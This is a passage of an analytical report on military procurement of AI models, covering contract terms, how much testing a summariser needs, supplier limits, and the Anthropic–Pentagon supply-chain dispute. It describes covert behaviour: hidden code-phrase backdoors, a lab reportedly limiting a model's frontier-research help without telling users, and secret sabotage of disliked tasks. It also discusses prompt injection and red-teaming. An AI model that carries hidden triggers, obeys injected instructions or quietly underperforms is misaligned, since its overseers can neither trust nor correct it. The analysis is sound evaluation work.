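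Other parts of the draft would have given the buyer real evidence. The government could have run automated tests on the live system whenever it liked and kept the questions secret, which makes it harder for a supplier to train for the test. Suppliers had to make a reasonable effort to offer 30 days with a new major version before withdrawing the old one, and 15 days with a minor one. They had seven days to report any change they identified that materially weakened the safety guardrails. The system had to link to and quote from the sources it retrieved, which is close to what the intelligence unit wants from its summariser.

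The draft also required suppliers to keep their staff from reading government data unless this was strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. This protects secrets but makes it harder for a lab to notice that a customer is breaking the lab's usage policy.

GSA published a much narrower version in June after industry pushed back. A law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), says that the new licence covers only the purposes in the contract and that suppliers need not disclose source code, weights or trade secrets. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA removed the any-lawful-purpose licence. Another law firm's alert, *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), says that GSA also dropped the ban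 on policy-based refusals. The June version was still a proposal, with comments due by 3 August.

So GSA withdrew roughly the term that Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to put in all its AI contracts. It is hard to say how much this reveals about buyer power, because GSA was consulting the whole industry about a standard clause, so the companies could object together, while the Pentagon was negotiating with a few labs competing for the same work.

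### How many tests are enough

Suppose the unit's commander will accept the summariser only if fewer than 1% of its morning summaries contain a serious error, such as reporting a withdrawal as an advance. The unit runs the model on reports from past mornings, and analysts check each summary. How many summaries in a row without a serious error would be enough for the commander to accept it?

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent summaries are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of 100 clean summaries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so 100 clean summaries are weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. The chance of 299 clean summaries is just under 5%, so if the model gets through 299 without a serious error, the unit can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Dividing three by the rate gives about the number of clean trials needed, which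 is 300 for 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%.

The table assumes that an analyst needs four hours to check one summary against several hundred reports.

| Error rate to rule out | What that rate means for the unit | Trials needed with no error | Trials needed if one error turns up | Checking time with no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A bad summary every ten days | 29 | 46 | about 120 hours |
| 1% | Three or four a year | 299 | 473 | about 1,200 hours |
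| 0.1% | One in about three years | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 12,000 hours |
| 0.01% | One in about 27 years | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 120,000 hours |

An analyst works about 170 hours in a month. To rule out a 1% error rate within the 30 days that Hegseth allowed for fielding a new model, the unit would need seven analysts working on the test full-time. To rule out a 0.1% error rate, it would need about seventy. It would also run short of material, because the 0.1% test requires reports from 2,995 mornings, which is more than eight years' worth.

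A short test can also reject good models. A model that makes a serious error in 0.5% of summaries has half the error rate the commander allows, but it has only a 22% chance of producing 299 summaries in a row without a serious error. To avoid rejecting good models, a buyer has to run more trials and allow a few errors.

A program can confirm in seconds that every sentence has a citation and that the cited report exists, but it can't as easily check whether the report supports the sentence. The unit could use a second model for that, but if the model misses half of the serious errors, the unit needs 598 clean results instead of 299 to support the same claim. The unit also has to check a sample by hand to estimate the miss rate.

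All of this assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the model will handle in service. Last year's reports may be a poor sample if a war breaks out in a region the unit hardly covered. Anyone who tests equipment in peacetime faces this problem, but it becomes much worse when an enemy studies the model.

### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that errors happen at random, but an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose an odd phrasing in an intercepted message makes the summariser leave out everything about one army brigade. If the phrasing appears by chance in one message in a million, a test of 3,000 ordinary mornings could easily miss it, and the unit would record an error rate close to zero. An enemy who discovers the phrasing can put it in every message that brigade sends. The summariser would then leave the brigade out of every summary, even though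 the test result was correct for the mornings it sampled.

Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt to inject an instruction had a 0.1% chance of working, independently of the others, the system would meet the commander's stricter standard. But an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success after 1,000 attempts, and about a 95% chance after 3,000, the same as the number of trials in the test. Real attackers do better than this because they learn from each failure, and they may be able to practise in private on a commercial version of the same model.

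Testers can respond by using a red team, a group that tries to break the system on purpose, and reporting how many hours or attempts it needed to break the model. This is more useful than an error rate for judging how the model would hold up against an enemy, but it mainly shows what that team could do in the time it had. Six hundred people working for a year might still break a model that six people could not break in two weeks. Directive 3000.09 accepts a similar limit in weapons testing. It calls for tests against "realistic and practicable" countermeasures, so somebody has to decide what an enemy could realistically do.

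### Why each update restarts it

The 299 clean summaries are evidence about one set of weights, used with one set of instructions and classifiers. When the lab replaces the weights, the unit has evidence about a model it no longer uses. The new version will probably do well on most of the same mornings, but that expectation rests on the lab's general record. The 95% figure came from counting summaries, so the unit has to count again with the new version before it can repeat the claim.

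Small changes can also matter, including a new classifier around a model whose weights haven't changed. A lab that trains a model to be less cautious about weapons may unintentionally make it less cautious about doubtful sources too.

The unit can reuse its old test cases on each new version and look closely at the mornings where the old and new versions differ. This finds many faults with little work. It works less well each time the unit sends its failures back to the lab to fix, because the lab then trains on those cases and they stop being a fair sample. If a lab updates the model every two months and the unit wants to rule out a 1% error rate each time, it needs about 1,800 fresh mornings a year, but a year has only 365.

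The Orange Book's evaluators couldn't keep up with new versions either, even though they were reviewing designs that engineers could explain line by line. For a fast-changing model, a buyer can realistically keep a 1% claim up to date for a few important jobs. A 0.1% claim needs automated checking or a frozen version, and a frozen version conflicts with the 30-day rule.

### What a buyer can check from outside

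Most military buyers see neither the weights nor the training data of a closed model. They can still check a good deal.

Availability is the easiest to check. The unit can disconnect its network from the outside world and see whether the summariser still works. If a trusted cloud company hosts the model, that company can check that nobody has changed the weights by computing a digital fingerprint of the file each day, without showing the weights to anyone. Inspectors can examine a lab's locks, logs and staff vetting as they do any contractor's, but they can't confirm this way that nobody slipped poisoned documents into the training data years earlier.

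A buyer can also verify common behaviour by sampling, and a military has an advantage over most customers because it can test on classified reports. Labs train on so much public text that a model's training data may already include the questions in a public test, which would inflate its score. Classified reports are much less likely to be in that data, so the unit's own archive makes an unusually reliable test, as long as the unit doesn't hand it over for training.

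Refusals are easy to count for the same reason. The Pentagon can send a model a thousand lawful requests and see how many it turns down. A model that accepts a request and then does the work badly is harder to catch, because someone has to know what good work looks like.

Testing mostly can't detect rare behaviour. If someone has trained a model to act differently when it sees a certain code phrase, no practical number of ordinary tests will find the phrase. Access to the weights would help researchers look for it but wouldn't guarantee that they find it. Tests also mostly can't show whether a model will stay aligned in situations that the testers haven't thought of. For these requirements the buyer depends on the lab's account of how it trained the model and what it found in its own tests. Under Section 1533 the Pentagon must set documentation requirements, which will be most useful if an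 independent assessor can question the lab's staff and rerun some of the tests.

Limits on use reverse the problem, because the military knows how it uses the model and the supplier often doesn't. When Anthropic's contract limits how the Pentagon can use Claude Gov, the company has to rely largely on the Pentagon to report any breach.

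## How suppliers limit and shape military use

A supplier has six main ways to limit or shape what a military does with its model. They are listed from easiest to hardest for the customer to undo.

| Means | How the customer can get round it | Does it work on a classified network the supplier can't see into? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Break them unnoticed, or demand new ones | Only if the customer chooses to comply |
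| Account suspension | Move the work to another supplier | No |
| Filters around the model | Get whoever runs them to loosen them | Only if the customer leaves them on |
| Hosting | Insist on running the model itself | No, the supplier has already given this up |
| Trained-in refusals | Reword the request or split it up; retrain the model if it has the weights | Yes, within limits |
| Choice of the next version | Keep the old version or change labs | Yes |

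To enforce a contract term, a supplier has to find out about a breach and then sue or stop serving the customer. Secrecy makes breaches hard to discover. According to Biddle, when Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the US military had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. Contract terms still have some force, because officials and their lawyers often follow rules even when nobody outside can check. The Pentagon probably would not have fought so hard to remove Anthropic's terms if they had no effect.

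A company that runs the service can suspend a customer by disabling its account in minutes, without going to court. But on a classified network, the company usually has no account to disable.

Filters can block a request that the model would answer, and whoever operates them decides how strict they are. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can also look for patterns across thousands of requests and keep the model out of places with no network connection, such as the inside of a drone.

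A trained-in refusal is part of the weights, so it works wherever the model runs. But the model usually has information only about the current task. If an analyst asks the summariser to list everyone named in 200 reports, that is ordinary work and the model should do it. Another office could make the same request 50,000 times with records bought from data brokers and build files on millions of Americans. Each request would look as ordinary as the analyst's. Training can therefore enforce a ban on helping to design a nerve agent much better than a ban on mass surveillance, because identifying mass surveillance requires knowing the scale and purpose of the whole operation.

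The lab's choice of what to build next is the hardest for a customer to undo. It determines which languages the next model will handle well, how long it can work unsupervised, and whether a version will be small enough to run on a drone. A military can reject the result, but it can't make the lab's model itself. This influence is slow and can't stop an operation already under way. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic similarly says it can influence the Pentagon's use of its models only before deployment. Emil Michael, the under secretary, argued in a declaration that the company could also affect the models afterwards, partly through engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon can give those engineers access and that they work under its supervision.

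### OpenAI's agreement of February 2026

OpenAI relied on filters and hosting as well as contract terms. It reached its agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026 and announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores.

The contract wording that OpenAI published is narrower than the red lines. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. It also may not take over other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules. The clause therefore adds no requirement for human involvement beyond those rules. Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, for example, doesn't require someone to approve every shot.

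The original surveillance clause had a similar problem. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but tied this to existing surveillance law, which lets agencies buy a lot of personal data from brokers. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, accepted that the wording "left legitimate questions unanswered". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went back to Michael to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

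On 2 March OpenAI published two additional clauses. The first bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with commercially bought personal data. This was a gain because it rules out surveillance that the law alone may allow.

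Critics then turned to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". When an American agency spies on a foreigner abroad, it may also pick up messages from Americans in contact with that person. Intelligence agencies call this incidental collection and don't treat those Americans as targets. The published clauses don't settle whether an analyst may later use the model to search the collected messages for an American's name. Senator Warren's office asked the Pentagon in July whether its AI agreements allow incidental surveillance.

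OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Neither of the two new clauses contains this promise. The Intercept (2026) reported that Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted the promise was anywhere in the contract. Carson's super PAC gets some of its money from Anthropic, but his doubt is reasonable while the full text remains secret.

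Another dispute is whether looser rules in the future would loosen OpenAI's contract. OpenAI says they wouldn't, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today". A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said nothing OpenAI had released would stop the policies from changing. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post, argues that contract law doesn't usually freeze "lawful" at the date of signing, and that the Pentagon can rewrite many of the relevant rules itself. The published text only partly supports OpenAI. It cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but in a sentence about testing, while the sentence on human control refers only to whatever law, regulation or policy requires.

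Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, makes the broader criticism that a limit defined by reference to the law leaves the Pentagon to interpret it. This is a serious problem for a supplier that has only a contract to rely on.

OpenAI's best answer is that it doesn't rely on the contract's wording alone. It also has cloud hosting, filters and security-cleared staff, and it says it could terminate the contract after a breach. If these safeguards work as described, OpenAI could notice and block a prohibited use even if a Pentagon lawyer had approved it. OpenAI also says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on board, and that it won't supply one. That argument works well for a drone whose radio link is jammed, but while the link works, a model in the cloud could still choose the drone's targets.

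Outsiders can't tell how much power OpenAI has. Biddle obtained an amendment dated 27 February with a section headed "System Oversight", but the government had blacked out that whole section. The amendment allows OpenAI to send engineers to combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations, to help staff use the system. Those engineers might spot misuse, but their main job is to make the product work for the customer. It is also unclear what would happen if OpenAI's filters blocked a lawful use, since the Pentagon has bought the system for all lawful purposes.

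### What the other companies agreed to

Google accepted weaker limits in April 2026. Its Pentagon contract, quoted in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, allows "any lawful governmental purpose". According to the contract, Google did not intend its models for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight, and the Pentagon "should not" use them for either. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, pointed out that "should not" places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, whereas "shall not" would. The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

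Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The agreement's published wording gives Google little power to act on that belief.

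Google still refuses some military work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. The Next Web described this as a line between selling general access and building particular weapons, and doubted that the line means much on a classified network. The Pentagon could connect Gemini to a swarm that another company had built, but the engineering would have to be done without Google's help.

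Less is known about the other suppliers. xAI agreed to classified use in February, and Fortune (2026) lists it with Microsoft among the companies that accepted terms similar to Google's. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which announced the eight deals in May, describes the permitted use only as "lawful operational use". It names Microsoft and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, but not Meta. Meta's main military terms are in the licence for its open-weight Llama models. The licence prohibits military use, but since November 2024 Meta has exempted US national security agencies and their contractors, and it later extended the exemption to several allies.

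| Company | What it rules out | Who interprets the limit | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Intentional domestic surveillance; directing weapons or making high-stakes decisions where the rules require a person | The Pentagon reads the law; OpenAI sets its own filters | OpenAI says it can terminate |
| Google | Nothing enforceable in the published wording | The Pentagon | No remedy published; Google can't veto lawful operations |
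| xAI | No military limits published | Apparently the Pentagon | Not published |
| Microsoft | Mass surveillance of civilians, under its general terms; Pentagon terms not published | Microsoft, for its ordinary cloud customers | It can disable services |
| Meta (Llama) | Military use, except by approved governments and their contractors | Meta | Meta can end the licence and demand deletion, but can't remove the copies |

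Any of these rows could change if the full contracts become public. The papers Biddle obtained for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but the government had not yet released the two companies' contracts for classified networks. Warren asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether OpenAI's had changed between February and May. OpenAI said in September that its signed agreement still reflects its three red lines.

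### What happened when suppliers refused

Google has also tried refusing a whole project. In 2017 it began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a protest letter in 2018 and about a dozen resigned. Google announced it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published AI principles in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

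After Google refused to continue the work, Palantir and other contractors took it over, and Anthropic's models later became part of it. Google's refusal determined what its own engineers worked on, but it didn't stop the military from using AI this way.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, and needed no outside body's agreement because it had made the promise only to itself. More than 600 employees signed a letter against the classified deal in April 2026, but management went ahead with it, and staff learned of the deal from the news. Employees had more influence in 2018, when the contract at issue was small and few senior leaders were prepared to defend it. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* reported in October that two researchers had left, but the agreement remains in place so far.

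Microsoft limited one military customer's use by suspending services. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It kept its other contracts with the ministry.

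Microsoft could suspend the service because the data was on its own computers. Even so, it learned of the problem from journalists. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content, out of respect for privacy. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere before the suspension. The suspension ended Microsoft's involvement and probably caused the unit some trouble, but there is little reason to think it ended the surveillance. Microsoft could not have cut off access if the recordings had been on a classified network in Israel.

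Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, shows how much more a supplier can do when it runs a service that forces depend on in battle. After the Russian invasion of 2022, Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink for communications and drone control. That September, Ukraine sent explosive naval drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, where Starlink had no coverage. Ukrainian officials asked Elon Musk to turn it on, but he refused, later saying that SpaceX would have been complicit in a major escalation of the war. His biographer first wrote that Musk had ordered existing coverage switched off, then corrected this. In 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered working coverage shut off during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, also in September 2022. SpaceX disputed the report.

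Musk did not need to show that Ukraine had broken a contract, and Ukraine had no other network to use. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had also taken steps to stop Ukrainian forces from using Starlink to control drones. That June, the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine under its own contract.

A supplier can't interrupt a military operation through a frontier model that runs inside a closed military network. If the model runs in the supplier's cloud, the supplier might be able to, because a filter update could block a task halfway through the operation. The protections that make OpenAI's limits more credible than Anthropic's therefore also make the military more dependent on OpenAI.

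### Who should decide

The Pentagon objects to these limits on democratic as well as practical grounds. Voters choose the president and Congress, who control the armed forces, and courts can review much of what they do, but nobody elected Altman, Amodei or Musk. A company's rules may reflect its owner's opinions, its staff's politics or its sales abroad, and it can change them overnight. It also lacks the secret intelligence that might show why an operation is necessary. And if each supplier wrote its own rules, an officer would have to remember which tasks each model could be used for. Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" over the military.

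The companies reply that refusing to sell something is different from giving orders. Amodei has written that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic accepts in its brief that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and that two parties who can't agree on terms shouldn't work together. A supplier may also know something about its product that the customer doesn't. A helicopter maker that refuses to certify its aircraft for a heavier load is judging what the aircraft can do, not directing the war.

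That comparison suits autonomous weapons fairly well, since a lab knows a lot about how often its model makes things up. It suits surveillance less well, because the lab would object even if the model sorted through Americans' records with perfect accuracy. Part of Anthropic's argument is that the law hasn't caught up with what AI can reveal from large amounts of personal data. That may be right, but it is a political judgement that engineers have no special authority to make, though they have the same right as any other seller to turn down work they think is wrong.

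The objection is much stronger against Musk's decision over Crimea than against a limit that a lab states before it signs a contract. A commander who knows the limit in advance can buy another model or plan without one, but has neither option if the service is lost during an attack. The objection would also be stronger if every leading lab refused the same use together, because a few companies could then decide what the armed forces were able to do, but in 2026 most of them agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

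"Any lawful use" is also less democratic than it sounds, because Congress has passed few laws on military AI, and Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing limits. Executive branch officials therefore make most of the decisions, and a later secretary can change their rules without a vote. Tillipman calls the American approach of regulating AI by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate", and that criticism applies to the Pentagon's preferred clause as much as to the labs' restrictions. A statute would answer the democratic objection better than either, because legislators would have to defend it in public and it would bind every supplier and every secretary. No such statute existed when Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions in February 2026, and the Pentagon turned to its legal powers over suppliers and to Anthropic's rivals.

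## Legal compulsion and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

An ordinary customer's strongest threat is to stop buying, but a government can also forbid others to buy, order a company to supply it, and prosecute people who disobey. These legal powers don't depend on how much the government spends, so they can hurt a supplier that would lose little if its Pentagon contract ended. But officials need a statute that covers what they want to do, and the company can make them defend their reasons in court.

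In February 2026 the Pentagon went from bargaining with Anthropic to threatening it with two of these powers in a single meeting.

### The deadline and the ban

Anthropic still insisted on two restrictions, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary, had been trading emails and draft contract wording since December. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people, and that surveillance law hadn't been written with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

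The Pentagon's spokesman replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, according to a Fox News story carried by the radio station WFMD. The dispute was over who would set the limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered "any lawful use" wording into all AI contracts in January.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. The government didn't dispute Anthropic's account of the meeting, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised in its August ruling. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". Then he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He said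 he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this meant that a company that sold boots to the Army could no longer use Claude to answer emails from its civilian customers. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this ban, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

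Agencies began removing Claude the same day. On Monday 2 March, one business day after the announcement, Michael finished a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes

Hegseth made the designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both laws let him exclude a supplier from certain purchases. Their wording is similar, but a few differences turned out to matter a great deal.

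| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court that hears a challenge | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
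| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |

Hegseth's post goes further than either law. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, explained that the label stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Contractors can still use Claude in work for other customers.

Anthropic had 60 days to challenge an exclusion under the 2018 act, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. It sued in both courts after five days, on 9 March. The early orders conflicted. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the California district court blocked the President's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of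 financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon got AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacking. Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly which uses it objected to, and she couldn't see how insisting on a contract term made a company a potential adversary.

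The government's evidence was thin and kept changing. Michael's memo supplied the whole rationale, and its main warning was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He repeated this warning in a court declaration on 17 March. He dropped it in a second declaration a week later and discussed only the danger that a new version might contain something hidden. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic as the only remaining rationale.

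Hegseth had also skipped required steps. Section 3252 requires the secretary to decide that nothing less drastic would work and to tell Congress what else he considered. In his letters to the committees, he asserted that conclusion but listed no alternatives. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Lin held that the ban violated due process because Anthropic had no chance to respond before it took effect.

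She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's other actions didn't fit a real fear of sabotage either. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defence, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

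Lin ruled for Anthropic on all its main claims except the claim that the President had exceeded his powers. But she left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and buy from any company it liked. So even the case Anthropic won only protected it from being punished for its terms, and did not give it a right to sell on those terms.

Lin relied on undisputed evidence that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version of Claude. The government offered nothing to show that the tests were inadequate, which settles the point in a lawsuit. But this part of the ruling is weaker than it looks, because tests can miss a rare hidden trigger, and a better-prepared government lawyer could have argued this much more forcefully.

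### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court reached the opposite result on the other statute, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes the key definitions. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition involves a bad motive, so a supplier is a risk if it might arrange its product not to do something the Pentagon wants. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but found them irrelevant.

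Anthropic's best factual point was that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The court accepted this but focused on the next model. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and the Pentagon can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Both points apply to every lab's models.

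The majority was far more lenient than Lin about procedure. It thought Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude. It also held that any failure to give notice had done no harm, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its materials on 19 March, considered the company's reply and rejected it on 3 June.

The two courts don't contradict each other on the definitions, since Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, but they disagree about why Hegseth acted. The majority found that he excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for what it said about AI regulation. The ultimatum supports this, since Hegseth made the designation depend on the term two days before Amodei's public refusal. But Lin pointed out that the government also claimed to fear secret changes to the model whatever the contract said, a risk that signing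 wouldn't have removed. Hegseth probably had both motives. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its systems, while anger at Anthropic's publicity better explains why it didn't simply end the contract.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). Her dissent focused on the statute's list of verbs. Courts often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it. If a landlord forbids tenants to "smash, burn or otherwise alter" the furniture, a tenant who moves a chair nearer the window hasn't broken the rule. Henderson argued that "otherwise manipulate" likewise means subversive acts carried out by deception, because it comes after sabotage and malicious functions.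 On her reading, it doesn't cover an "honest and upfront" restriction in a contract.

She also argued that if "manipulate" requires no bad motive, as in the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Any company that replaced Anthropic would then have to accept the Pentagon's terms or face the same label.

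The text partly supports both readings. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law says "an adversary", and it put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs. Both choices support the majority. But under the majority's definition, "manipulate" covers nearly everything a manufacturer does to a product, so the other verbs in the list add little, while Henderson's reading leaves them some meaning of their own.

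### The petition and the outside briefs

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Seventeen former officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, backed the petition a week later. They noted that Congress sends every challenge under the 2018 act to this one court, so the decision applies nationwide, as Vincent reported.

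The full court had apparently not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. Until the court acts, the designation stands, and Anthropic's victory in California doesn't put Claude back on defence contracts.

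The docket shows fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs for Anthropic on 22 April and one for the government the next day. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, former service secretaries, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. ACT (2026), which represents small software companies, shared TechNet's worry that suppliers would turn away from government work. The supporting briefs didn't persuade the majority, but they show how widely the designation alarmed people, including some employees of companies that stood to gain from it.

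### The Pentagon's argument about dependence

The government's lawyers made their case partly with claims they later abandoned, so it is easy to underrate. It is stronger without those claims.

Suppose a mob attacks an embassy, and the intelligence unit wants its summariser to search the messages of several thousand people nearby, some of them Americans. The unit has twenty minutes. A Pentagon lawyer might call this an ordinary emergency search, and an Anthropic lawyer might call it mass surveillance. According to Michael's declaration, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin correctly observed that this concerned exceptions to the usage policy, not approval of operations in general, but exceptions are most likely to come up when there is no time to call.

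The supplier can also change its limits. Sharon Swingle, arguing for the government in May, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon might build a planning system around two restrictions it could accept and find a third in the next contract, after contractors had built Claude into hundreds of products. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only brief for the government, made a similar point after Lin's ruling. He complained in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a "mission-critical" supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

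A military should not have to prove bad intentions before it removes a model, just as an engineer can replace a doubtful bolt without proving that the manufacturer meant harm. Soldiers may die if the Pentagon trusts a model it shouldn't, whereas Anthropic loses some sales if the Pentagon wrongly distrusts one.

The fear of hidden changes also has some basis. *Claude现在是赛博田柯宇* (2026), a hostile commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), says that Anthropic's published description of its Fable 5 model acknowledged interfering with some frontier AI research in ways users couldn't see. It says Anthropic withdrew the measure on 11 June. The episode involved commercial customers, and Anthropic disclosed it, which a saboteur would not have done. But it suggests that a lab may limit what its model does for a customer, for reasons the lab considers good, without making the limit visible.

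These concerns are a good reason to stop buying Claude and to keep it out of weapons and intelligence systems, but they don't justify forbidding a contractor that makes boots to use it. They also apply at least as well to OpenAI, which, unlike Anthropic, can change its filters during an operation. The Pentagon would answer that it is less likely to clash with OpenAI, which agreed to all lawful uses. That may be so, but the argument then depends again on how much the Pentagon trusts each company.

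### What the ruling means for safety training

Under the majority's definitions, a lab that trains a model to refuse requests for nerve agent recipes is manipulating a product to deny a function, because it is skilfully arranging the model so that the model declines to allow a use. The table compares the results of the two readings for four things a lab might do.

| What the lab does | Majority's reading | Henderson's reading |
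|---|---|---|
| Trains the model to refuse help with nerve agents | Could be a risk | Not a risk |
| Trains the summariser to refuse to identify an army unit from weak evidence | Could be a risk | Not a risk |
| Writes a limit into the contract that the Pentagon rejects | A risk | Not a risk |
| Secretly trains the model to do bad work on tasks the lab dislikes | A risk | A risk |

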